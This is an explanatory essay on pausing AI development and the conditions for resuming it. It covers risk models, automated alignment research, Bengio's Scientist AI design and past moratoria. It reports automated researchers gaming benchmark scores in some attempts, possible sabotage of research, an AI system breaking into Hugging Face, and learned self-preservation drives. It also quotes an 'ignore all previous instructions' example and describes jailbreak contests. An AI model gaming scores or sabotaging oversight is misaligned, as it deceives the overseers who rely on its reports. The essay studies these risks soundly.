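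Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate is 5% to 10%, though the surveys asked a broader question. When he runs the scenario again with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the two thresholds don't change, because he lowers the cap in proportion. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and accepts the original cap needs much less from research. With a slower takeoff, in which development takes 36 months at full speed, the thresholds fall slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43% of the five-year value.

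The scenario is most useful for showing that a government would have to find out the lowest research productivity it can't rule out. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If research turns out to be weak, strict rules can do harm. Suppose that research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and that full-speed development still carries a 75% risk. Keeping the monthly hazard under the cap would then take 52 months of delay and raise the overall chance of catastrophe to 95%, because people would spend years living with models that were already dangerous, and even a low monthly risk can add up to a high one over that time.

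### Two ways to spend a pause

A pause frees the computing power that the lab had been using for capability research. Gan compares a 12-month pause that gives this computing power to safety research with one that gives everything to customers. The first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 20%, and the second only to about 63%. The second still helps partly because researchers learn from the models in use, though at half the usual speed.

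Almost all of the difference comes from what researchers learn. If safety research achieved nothing, the pauses would still lower the risk by 4.9 and 3.6 percentage points, because the lab would catch up faster afterwards. If research were a quarter as productive as assumed, the safety pause would lower the risk by about 21 points and the customer pause by about 6.

The customer pause is easier to enforce, though. The AI Futures Project suggests it as a stopgap, since auditors would only have to check that companies were using their computing power to serve customers or leaving it idle. If a rule reserved some computing power for safety research, auditors would also have to distinguish that research from capability research, and most research probably involves both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of work done under such a rule, with limited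 exceptions. A company could still do capability research this way, but it would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with all its competitors.

Publishing safety experiments could also make them less relevant to companies' real systems, because companies might leave out their most advanced code to keep rivals from reading it. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with about 5% of computing power, a share small enough that it wouldn't be worrying if all of it went to capabilities, and increasing it to perhaps 25% once the rule seems to be producing safety progress.

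A safety pause may still help if safety research also advances capability somewhat. In one version of Gan's model, computing power spent on safety advances capability a fifth as effectively as capability research does. The safety pause then lowers the risk by 48.7 points instead of 54.8, still four times as much as the customer pause does. But Gan assumes that the lab obeys the rule. A lab that only pretended to do safety research would get little of this reduction in risk and would end the pause with stronger models.

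### Whether safety research needs newer models

In Gan's model, researchers can build up knowledge while capability stands still. The AI researcher Nora Belrose doubted in 2023 that alignment research could flourish under those conditions. She argued that nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first attempt, so researchers need to test their methods on AI systems and correct what goes wrong. In her view, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would confine them to models that developers could already align pretty well.

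She also thought that alignment and capability research were almost inseparable. Training a model on human preferences, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A government that tried to stop one kind of research might stop the other too, or make safety researchers wait for official approval of their experiments.

Belrose cited the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and did occasional experiments with toy systems. She thought this work had contributed very little at best, and that some of it had spread misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false theories would survive because nobody could test them, though she accepted that researchers would do some good work.

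The comparison with research before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no capable models, whereas during a pause they would keep every model that already existed. They would still have to wait for more capable ones, and how much that would hold them back depends on what they can learn from the models they have.

A few replies at the time questioned what GPT-4's good behaviour showed. One commenter thought that GPT-4 lacked the internal goals that might make a stronger AI dangerous, so developers' success in aligning it wasn't evidence about such an AI. Another said that existing tools couldn't distinguish a model that would behave well in any reasonable situation from one that had learned to do so only in situations like those in its training. Belrose replied that the answer depended on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and that evidence from language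 models so far suggested it would.

These replies count against Belrose's optimism about alignment but support her objection to pausing at GPT-4. If GPT-4 was too simple to have the dangerous fault, researchers limited to that model could hardly have studied the fault. A pause is more useful for research if it begins when models are strong enough to show the important faults but still weak enough for people to contain.

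Models in 2026 come much closer to this than GPT-4 did. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July had faults worth studying, and researchers could examine such models for years during a pause. They could also create faults on purpose. One commenter in 2023 suggested training a model to betray others in a simulated world, then counting how many rounds of further training it took to remove the tendency. This experiment doesn't need a newer model, although a newer model might give a different result.

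Belrose's point also bears on when to pause. The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment, a possibility Nick Bostrom also raises. Gan tests the idea by letting safety research become three times as productive by the end of development. Pausing at the start is still better, because knowledge gained then protects every later model. Waiting is better only if early knowledge also loses half its value along the way. In this case, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start. The gain is small, and the AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to act later may never do so.

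### Automated researchers

Today's models could also do some of the research during a pause, though it is unclear how much they could achieve without stronger successors. Carlsmith, who puts much of his hope in automated alignment research, says that the amount of time still matters even if AI systems do most or all of the work.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported an experiment that gives part of the answer. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, and had them correct the behaviour of small language models, one fault at a time. There were ten faults:

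- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- obeying disguised requests for harmful help (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in documents or other data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a given source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
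- concealing uncertainty

Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program tested it on three to five benchmarks. The automated researchers could read each other's results and try again for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' data. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

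On each benchmark, a method was measured by the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that it closed. Its score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 64% of one gap and 36% of the other would score √(0.64 × 0.36) = 48%. A method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero, so one that closed 90% of the first gap and none of the second would score zero.

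For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on another benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke a fault, these methods also reduced it in almost every comparison. But when the automated researchers tried to improve the score on only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

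The improvement was sometimes modest. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy comparisons, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap, leaving at least 71%. In Gan's scenario, the last model's hazard must fall below 2% of its original level. Benchmark scores don't measure the chance of catastrophe, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give some idea of how much further a safe method might have to go.

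### Human and automated research compared

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest favored the automated researchers, who could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the automated researchers had little to beat there. Chen and colleagues accept that the result isn't a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading labs might have done better with more time and resources.

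Price may matter more than who won. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip on which it trained the small model, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours would therefore cost

5 × 48 × $4 = $960,

which would pay one person for 6.4 hours. During a pause, researchers could run thousands of such searches if the rules left them enough computing power.

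Human ideas didn't help the automated researchers either. Chen and colleagues told them to start from a human idea in 30 runs, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the automated researchers chose their own direction. But people had already decided which ten faults to work on and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, automated researchers look for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Human researchers might therefore do the most good during a pause by designing tests for faults that nobody can yet measure.

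Another of their experiments comes closer to what a safe resumption would require, because the AI model doing the research was weaker than the one it trained. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

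If weaker models can reliably align slightly stronger ones, developers could use existing models during a pause to prepare the next generation. The result from Chen and colleagues is only weak evidence that they can. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the same index, so the difference in capability was small. Anthropic had already given the early version some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to judge it.

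### From known faults to unknown ones

All these experiments concern faults that people already know how to measure. Some dangerous faults may appear only in stronger models, or may be too rare in today's models for anyone to have written a test. An automated researcher would then have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a proper test. Researchers could do both during a pause, though they couldn't fully check the predictions until development resumed.

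Other faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. The automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test. If each test took a week, a team running them one at a time would finish 52 in a year. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This is one of the better reasons for a pause, because alignment research that relies on slow tests can catch up only while capability is not advancing.

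The automated researchers sometimes cheated as well. Chen and colleagues examined all 1,601 of their attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating. But these automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable one might tamper with the scoring or choose only its best runs.

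A pause gives some protection against sabotage by automated researchers, because people would have had a long time to study the models doing the research. The AI Futures Project makes a related proposal for slowing development without stopping it. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research, which would delay when AI systems could sabotage that research.

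*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is mainly about unintentional errors. Many important parts of alignment research are vague tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe. Automated research on these tasks could produce convincing work containing serious mistakes that neither people nor the AI systems would notice. Developers would then build the next system wrongly believing that it was aligned.

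Wrongly believing that a method is safe is worse for a pause than finding no method. If researchers fail and know it, governments can extend the pause or resume development knowing the risk. If researchers wrongly believe they have succeeded, governments may lift the pause because of that mistake. Suppose everybody in Gan's scenario believes safety research has halved the last model's hazard enough times to bring it down to the cap, but half of those halvings did not happen. The true hazard would be √57, or about 7.6, times the cap. That is about 0.37 a month, which means roughly a 31% chance of catastrophe within a month.

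Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using benchmarks, rather than anyone's opinion, to judge whether a method worked. Their results are therefore most relevant to a pause that ends in small steps, where each new model is only slightly stronger than the ones that helped align it and researchers have time at each step to look for faults the benchmarks missed. They are much less relevant to going straight from today's models to superintelligence. Small steps would still be dangerous if the same mistake passed every check. The frozen models would help align the next generation, which would help align the one after it, and each might inherit the mistake while the models became more dangerous.

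## How cheap and how safe a method must be to end a pause

When a pause ends, the unsafe method will still exist and be cheaper than the safe one, so people need a plan for getting developers to use the safe method.

### Three ways to use a costly method

The simplest hope is that the safe method's extra computing requirement shrinks until developers choose the method anyway. Ordinary algorithmic progress won't achieve this if it helps both methods equally. A safe method that needs four times the computing power of the unsafe one will still need four times as much after both become ten times as efficient. Researchers would have to improve the safe method's efficiency relative to the unsafe one's. If they halved the extra requirement every year, it would fall from 300% to about 19% in four years.

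Developers might accept the remaining 19% for commercial reasons. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI. A company might therefore pay more for a system it could insure. But insurers have little reason to include the risk of a catastrophe in their prices if nobody could make a claim afterward.

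Governments could instead license development by the safe method and keep unsafe methods illegal. Development could then resume, but governments would still have to coordinate, because inspectors would have to enforce the rule. Within one country, Carlsmith favours an independent regulator that would require evidence at least as detailed as regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight. He says this is vastly more than AI companies have to provide now.

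A costly method could also be enough for a limited time. Licensed developers would use their safe systems to look for better safety methods and to strengthen defences against dangerous AI, for instance by repairing software flaws or detecting secret data centres. Unsafe projects would have to stay behind the licensed developers only until this work succeeded. The next safe method might then be cheap enough to need no enforcement, or the defences might be strong enough to contain whatever an unsafe project built.

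### How far enforcement must hold rivals back

Suppose, using invented figures, that the safe method needs 4 times the computing power of the unsafe one for the same capability. Governments hold every unlicensed project to a tenth of the licensed project's computing power. The licensed project gets only a quarter of the usual benefit from its chips, but each unlicensed project has only a tenth as many. The licensed project's effective advantage is therefore

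10 / 4 = 2.5.

The licensed project keeps this advantage as long as both sides' algorithms improve equally fast. If it had 10 times the unlicensed project's computing power but the safe method needed 20 times as much as an unsafe one, its advantage would be 10 / 20 = 0.5, and the unlicensed project would be ahead. To keep the licensed project ahead, enforcement must restrict rivals' computing power by a larger factor than the safety tax.

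| Computing power the safe method needs | Rivals held to a quarter | Rivals held to a tenth | Rivals held to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 times | 1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 20 times | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |

A 2.5-fold advantage gives less protection than it seems to, because an unlicensed project can be dangerous without overtaking the licensed one. It only has to reach the level at which an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. If both sides' effective computing power grows sixfold a year, an unlicensed project reaches that level about six months after the licensed one, so developers have only six months to build defences with their safe systems. If growth slowed to twofold a year, they would have about 16 months, and if governments also held rivals to a hundredth, they would have more than four and a half years. Slowing the licensed project therefore helps too, provided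 that the unlicensed ones slow down with it.

A licensed project can lose its lead while it waits for approval. If it makes no progress while an unlicensed project becomes three times as efficient each year, a 2.5-fold advantage disappears in ten months. Regulators would have to finish their checks before then or restrict rivals further in the meantime.

Strict enforcement could also give one developer a dangerous advantage. If a government limits all rivals to a hundredth of the computing power its own developer uses, and that developer's safe method needs only four times as much computing power, the developer still has a 25-fold advantage. Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if one country used military dominance to enforce it. He sees no neutral third party that could license development between states instead.

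### How Scientist AI would work

The main candidate for a method that could fit within these limits is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the lead signatory of the 2023 open letter. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that grew out of his concerns about AI, is trying to build it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger of current systems to implicit agency: goals that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect. A model that learns from human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then often train it further to give answers people like, which rewards it for how its answers affect people. Scientist AI would predict what agents do without being an agent itself.

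Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

Before training, developers would label direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics as facts, and everything else only as a record that somebody wrote or said it. If a thousand websites claim that a medicine works, the data would contain a thousand facts about what websites claim, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the medicine works. People could then find out what is probably true, not just what people would say. If someone tried to hijack the system by writing "ignore all previous instructions", the data would likewise record that someone wrote those words, and the system would not treat them as a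 command.

A predictor might still learn to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and can make the prediction come true by playing badly. To remove the incentive, developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data. They would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, or choose between versions of it on that basis. Bengio and his colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor could still estimate the consequences of an action when asked.

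For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the answer, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several such explanations. This takes more computation than a direct answer, but it gives people reasons they can inspect.

The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program queries it twice more, to estimate the chance of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. The program withholds any answer that would raise the chance of harm by more than a set amount. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates that the procedure has a 55% chance of working and that releasing this figure has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the program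 withholds the answer.

The same check could screen AI agents that other companies have built by ordinary methods. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* describes monitors that reject potentially dangerous inputs or outputs of agents nobody fully trusts. The earlier *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, also suggests using Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, including AI safety research. If Scientist AI worked, licensed developers could use it to make agents safer and to look for a cheaper successor.

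LawZero divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and wants to limit the first two. Aguirre's plan for tools also allows great intelligence without autonomy. He would set legal limits on what developers may build, whereas Bengio hopes to keep goals from forming in the AI.

### The argument that Scientist AI is safe

Bengio and colleagues don't claim that training would always produce a harmless Predictor. They derive an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous one:

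chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The Predictors that training could start from fall into groups according to how closely their estimates match the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

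They expect *R* to be tiny because a harmful plan would need many false safety judgements that fit together. In their example, the plan succeeds only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail lets through 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each of the 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the limit doesn't assume independence.

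But the number is so small only because the errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose a single flaw, such as a tendency to overlook harm that builds up slowly, caused all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors had that flaw, the chance of the whole pattern would be 1%. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge the related worry that something inside the Predictor could pursue a goal while producing coherent explanations. They argue that such a goal would either show up in those explanations or require a rare pattern of errors.

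They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for causing harm. However, nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. A regulator deciding whether to end a pause might therefore have a persuasive argument and tests that found no dangerous Predictors, but still not know how small the risk is.

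The argument also doesn't cover the dangers of people misusing an honest Predictor, mistakes from too little data, or several Predictors interacting. Fortune (2026) reported Bengio as saying that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that a technical solution alone is therefore not enough. According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), the system may also withhold information, although it should not lie. People could then miss a warning they hadn't thought to ask for.

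The largest gap concerns agents, which many customers want because they can carry out tasks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says Bengio has extended the design and believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. But the paper from that summer still leaves the safety case for such agents to future work. A guardrail that withholds actions also protects well only when doing nothing is safe. For example, an agent that stopped halfway through restarting a power station could cause the accident the guardrail was meant to prevent.

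### What Scientist AI might cost

According to Patriquin, LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 and hadn't decided what it would eventually sell. It aimed first to build a guardrail for other companies' models, and might later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Its executive director was seeking money from the Canadian government, partly for computing power. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core components at scale.

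No one can reliably estimate the safety tax of a design at this stage. Bengio thinks agents built this way might be more capable than ordinary ones because they would reason better, according to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published his interview. The tax would then be negative, and developers would want the method even without an agreement. The critics Wiblin mentions doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice. They also say that the most advanced AI is improving so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. A pause would weaken the second objection, because LawZero could catch up while the most advanced AI wasn't improving.

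Some of the design's extra computation would come from making at least three estimates for each guarded answer: the answer itself, the chance of harm if the program releases it, and the chance of harm if it doesn't. If each estimate averaged over ten explanations, the Predictor would evaluate about 30 explanations, each containing one or more statements. A company could save computation by checking only risky actions or by using a smaller Predictor, but a Predictor much weaker than the agent it checks might fail to predict the consequences of the agent's actions.

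The tax also includes the useful answers customers lose when the guardrail blocks them. They lose many if it blocks anything that might slightly raise the risk. Blocking only obvious dangers would reduce that loss but let more harm through. The size of the tax therefore depends on how safe people want the system to be.

### Systems with a proof of safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed a stricter kind of safe method, in which every AI system comes with a mathematical proof that it meets stated safety requirements. As Lennart Finke describes it in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, researchers would train an ordinary neural network, use interpretability techniques to extract the algorithm it had learned, and then prove that this algorithm meets the requirements. Safeguards at other layers of development would stop unsafe systems from running.

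Such proofs would help most with verification between rival states. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy for a computer to check, so one government wouldn't have to trust another's experts. But Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as unattainable.

A proof also covers only the requirements that people have written down. Someone could prove that a program never sends data to an unapproved computer, but to prove that it never harms anybody, they would first have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, since their guardrail needs a specification of which harms to prevent. They say that a definition able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Their guardrail can use an imperfect definition because, if training goes as they hope, the Predictor isn't optimising against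 it. A proof about a system with goals of its own would need a much better definition.

### Published conditions for resuming

The campaign group PauseAI asks for something close to this standard. Its page *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* suggests that development resume when people can build provably safe AI. It also gives a second condition, a "good enough consensus" that people know how to develop aligned AI however powerful it becomes. These tests are different because experts might agree on a method that nobody could prove safe, or someone might prove one property while experts still worried about others.

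The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and public support for building it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on consensus. According to Finke, it would also require controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

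| Proposal | What researchers must establish | What else must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Provable safety, or a good enough consensus on how to align AI of any power | Systems for careful and democratic development |
| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe | Public support |
| Draft treaty | Consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work | Controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project |

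The technical conditions don't limit the safety tax. Researchers could satisfy any of them with a method that needed 20 times the computing power, and developers would then be racing again, with the method too expensive for them to use. The draft treaty comes closest to dealing with this, because a single project without serious rivals can use a slow and expensive method. But Finke thinks such a project would take perhaps unprecedented coordination. And if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

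A condition based on consensus also gives people reasons to manipulate it. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition a treaty sets, whether or not this makes AI safer. Other people might try to keep the restrictions after safe development had become possible. Governments could appoint a council of experts to decide, but might disagree with the council about how much risk to accept, or about whether mass unemployment should count alongside extinction.

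Governments could use a practical test instead. Finke describes one by Zou and colleagues, who paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. After about 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had succeeded in all ten. But when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a pause ended as soon as a system passed a fixed amount of testing, the public might find its faults within a week.

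A lack of accidents is not good evidence of safety either. While a limit on computing power is in force, people can observe only the models it permits, and stronger ones may fail in new ways. Somebody who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an accident on purpose.

### When another year of delay is worth it

All these standards concern whether AI is safe enough. A 2026 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Carlsmith summarises, instead compares the risk from AI with the risk of waiting. It covers only people alive now, who might live much longer and better lives if someone built safe superintelligence. Some of them will die of other causes while they wait. Another year of delay is worthwhile for them only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than their chance of dying that year.

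Bostrom concludes that people now alive should generally want only a short delay, perhaps a few years at most, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Even a 99% risk at the start wouldn't by itself justify waiting a decade, because in his model the best length of delay depends roughly on how fast the risk falls.

Carlsmith accepts the comparison but thinks ignoring future generations is a glaring moral omission. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want, since few organise their lives around surviving until superintelligence arrives. He applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, which also faces a background risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI.

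They also use different figures for a person's chance of dying each year. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming an average of 40 years left to live. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For humanity as a whole, he uses 0.1% a year, which spreads his figure of 10% a century evenly. On his figures, delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose survival counts.

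Suppose that safe superintelligence would remove the background risk completely, and that the risk from AI starts at 20% and halves with each year of research. The risk from AI then falls by 10 percentage points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. The table shows the pause length that gives the best overall chance of survival.

| Background risk | Yearly figure | Best length of pause | Remaining risk from AI |
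|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Bostrom | 2.5% | 3 years | 2.5% |
| One person, Carlsmith | 0.75% | 4 years | 1.25% |
| Humanity, Carlsmith | 0.1% | 7 years | 0.16% |

The highest background risk is 25 times the lowest, but the best pauses differ by only four years because research soon removes most of the risk from AI. If research were slower and that risk took five years to halve, the best pause would last about 2 years on Bostrom's figure and about 24 on Carlsmith's figure for humanity.

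Under this rule, no fixed level of risk makes a method safe enough. A method that leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe would be safe enough if another year of research would cut that risk by only 0.05 percentage points, but not if a year's research would cut it by 0.5. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would continue a pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast safety research is reducing it.

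The rule has an uncomfortable consequence when research fails. If the risk is 20% and years of work have barely reduced it, another year of waiting does more harm than good under the rule, so development should resume despite the 20% risk. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that people will build superintelligence eventually and that waiting has no other benefit. Someone who thinks a ban can last for good, or who expects a different kind of research to succeed later, has no reason to accept it.

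Looking only one year ahead can also rule out a plan whose benefits take a long time to arrive. Suppose that enhancing human intelligence would leave the risk from AI at 20% for 25 years and then cut it to 5%. The yearly rule would rule out this plan because nothing improves in the first year. But humanity's background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to only about 2.5% over 25 years, far less than the 15-point reduction in AI risk. For the people alive at the start, however, waiting would be slightly worse than resuming immediately if their death rate were 0.75% a year, because about 17% of them would die during those 25 years.

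The background risk may also change during the pause. Carlsmith thinks the danger of a biological catastrophe could rise as existing AI helps more people acquire the necessary skills, which would make delay more dangerous. Less advanced AI tools might instead help people prevent pandemics and make waiting safer. The years after someone builds safe superintelligence could also still be dangerous. If superintelligence removed only half of the background risk, each year of delay would add half as much risk as it would if superintelligence removed all of it.

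Even so, Carlsmith finds it quite easy to believe that research could meet his threshold for at least a few years, if the risk from AI starts out moderately high. He expects a well-coordinated world would accept several years of restraint. Governments would have more trouble telling when to end the pause. If assessors could estimate the risk from AI only to within five points either way, they couldn't tell whether another year had cut it by half a point. The rule is probably more useful early in a pause, when research might be cutting the risk by several points a year, than near the end, when the decision is close.

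### Treaties that don't say when they are complete

A treaty could settle some of this in advance, but governments have rarely tried. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, missile defence, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. Finke finds that none of them includes criteria for ending the treaty completely because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a country can leave. For example, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either country withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The treaty also had a 15-year term, which the two countries could extend.

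An AI treaty would need such criteria more than a ban on biological weapons does, because countries generally expect that ban to last, whereas most proposed limits on AI are meant to be lifted one day. Finke looks for conditions that reflect the true level of risk, that governments can verify, that leave countries enough freedom, and that have worked before. He gives the most weight to the first. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of safety. Progress in safety research and in preparing society is a much better indicator, but it is harder to verify, and researchers haven't agreed how much would be enough.

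He therefore recommends writing the conditions later. Governments would sign a five-year agreement capping the computing power used to train an AI system, and would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. By the end of the agreement, people would have five years' experience of how the restrictions affected safety research. Once governments had accepted the conditions, they would gradually raise the cap as developers met them.

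A country could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading countries. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members could respond before that state pulled ahead. If no outside state had a realistic chance of building such systems, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

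His plan depends heavily on what happens if governments can't agree on conditions after five years. They may extend the agreement by two years or end it. But an extension also needs their agreement, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every condition and then refuse to extend. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions instead, so that no single government could block them. Governments could also make the restrictions continue until they agreed on conditions for lifting them. That would protect against development resuming without a safe method, but it would let a government that wanted a permanent ban block every proposal, including one based on a good method.

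## What ended earlier pauses

The treaties Finke surveyed had no completion criteria, but a group of biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974 said at the start what would end the halt.

### Genetic engineering and weakened bacteria

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that could copy it. The usual laboratory bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain might infect a researcher and spread.

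The halt was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition amounts to requiring a safe method, but the first could have ended the halt without one if the danger had turned out to be small.

The moratorium had no legal force, but by Berg's account everyone observed it. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly anybody yet had a product to sell.

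In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. A few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed rules. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks and filtered air. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. This biological containment had three levels, and the middle one allowed no more than one in 100 million bacteria to survive outside the laboratory.

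The effects of the two kinds of containment multiply. A flask might hold 10 billion bacteria. If an accident let out one in a million of them, 10,000 would escape. With a survival rate of one in 100 million, the expected number of survivors would be 0.0001, or about one for every 10,000 such accidents.

Some people at Asilomar thought the weakened bacteria would take weeks to make, but Roy Curtiss and his group at the University of Alabama needed about a year. They began with a mutant that couldn't make an essential part of its cell wall and should have burst without a supply of it. Some of the mutants survived by coating themselves in slime, so the group had to remove their ability to make slime too. The final strain, χ1776, was also sensitive to bile in the gut. It grew slowly, and many researchers found it a nuisance to work with.

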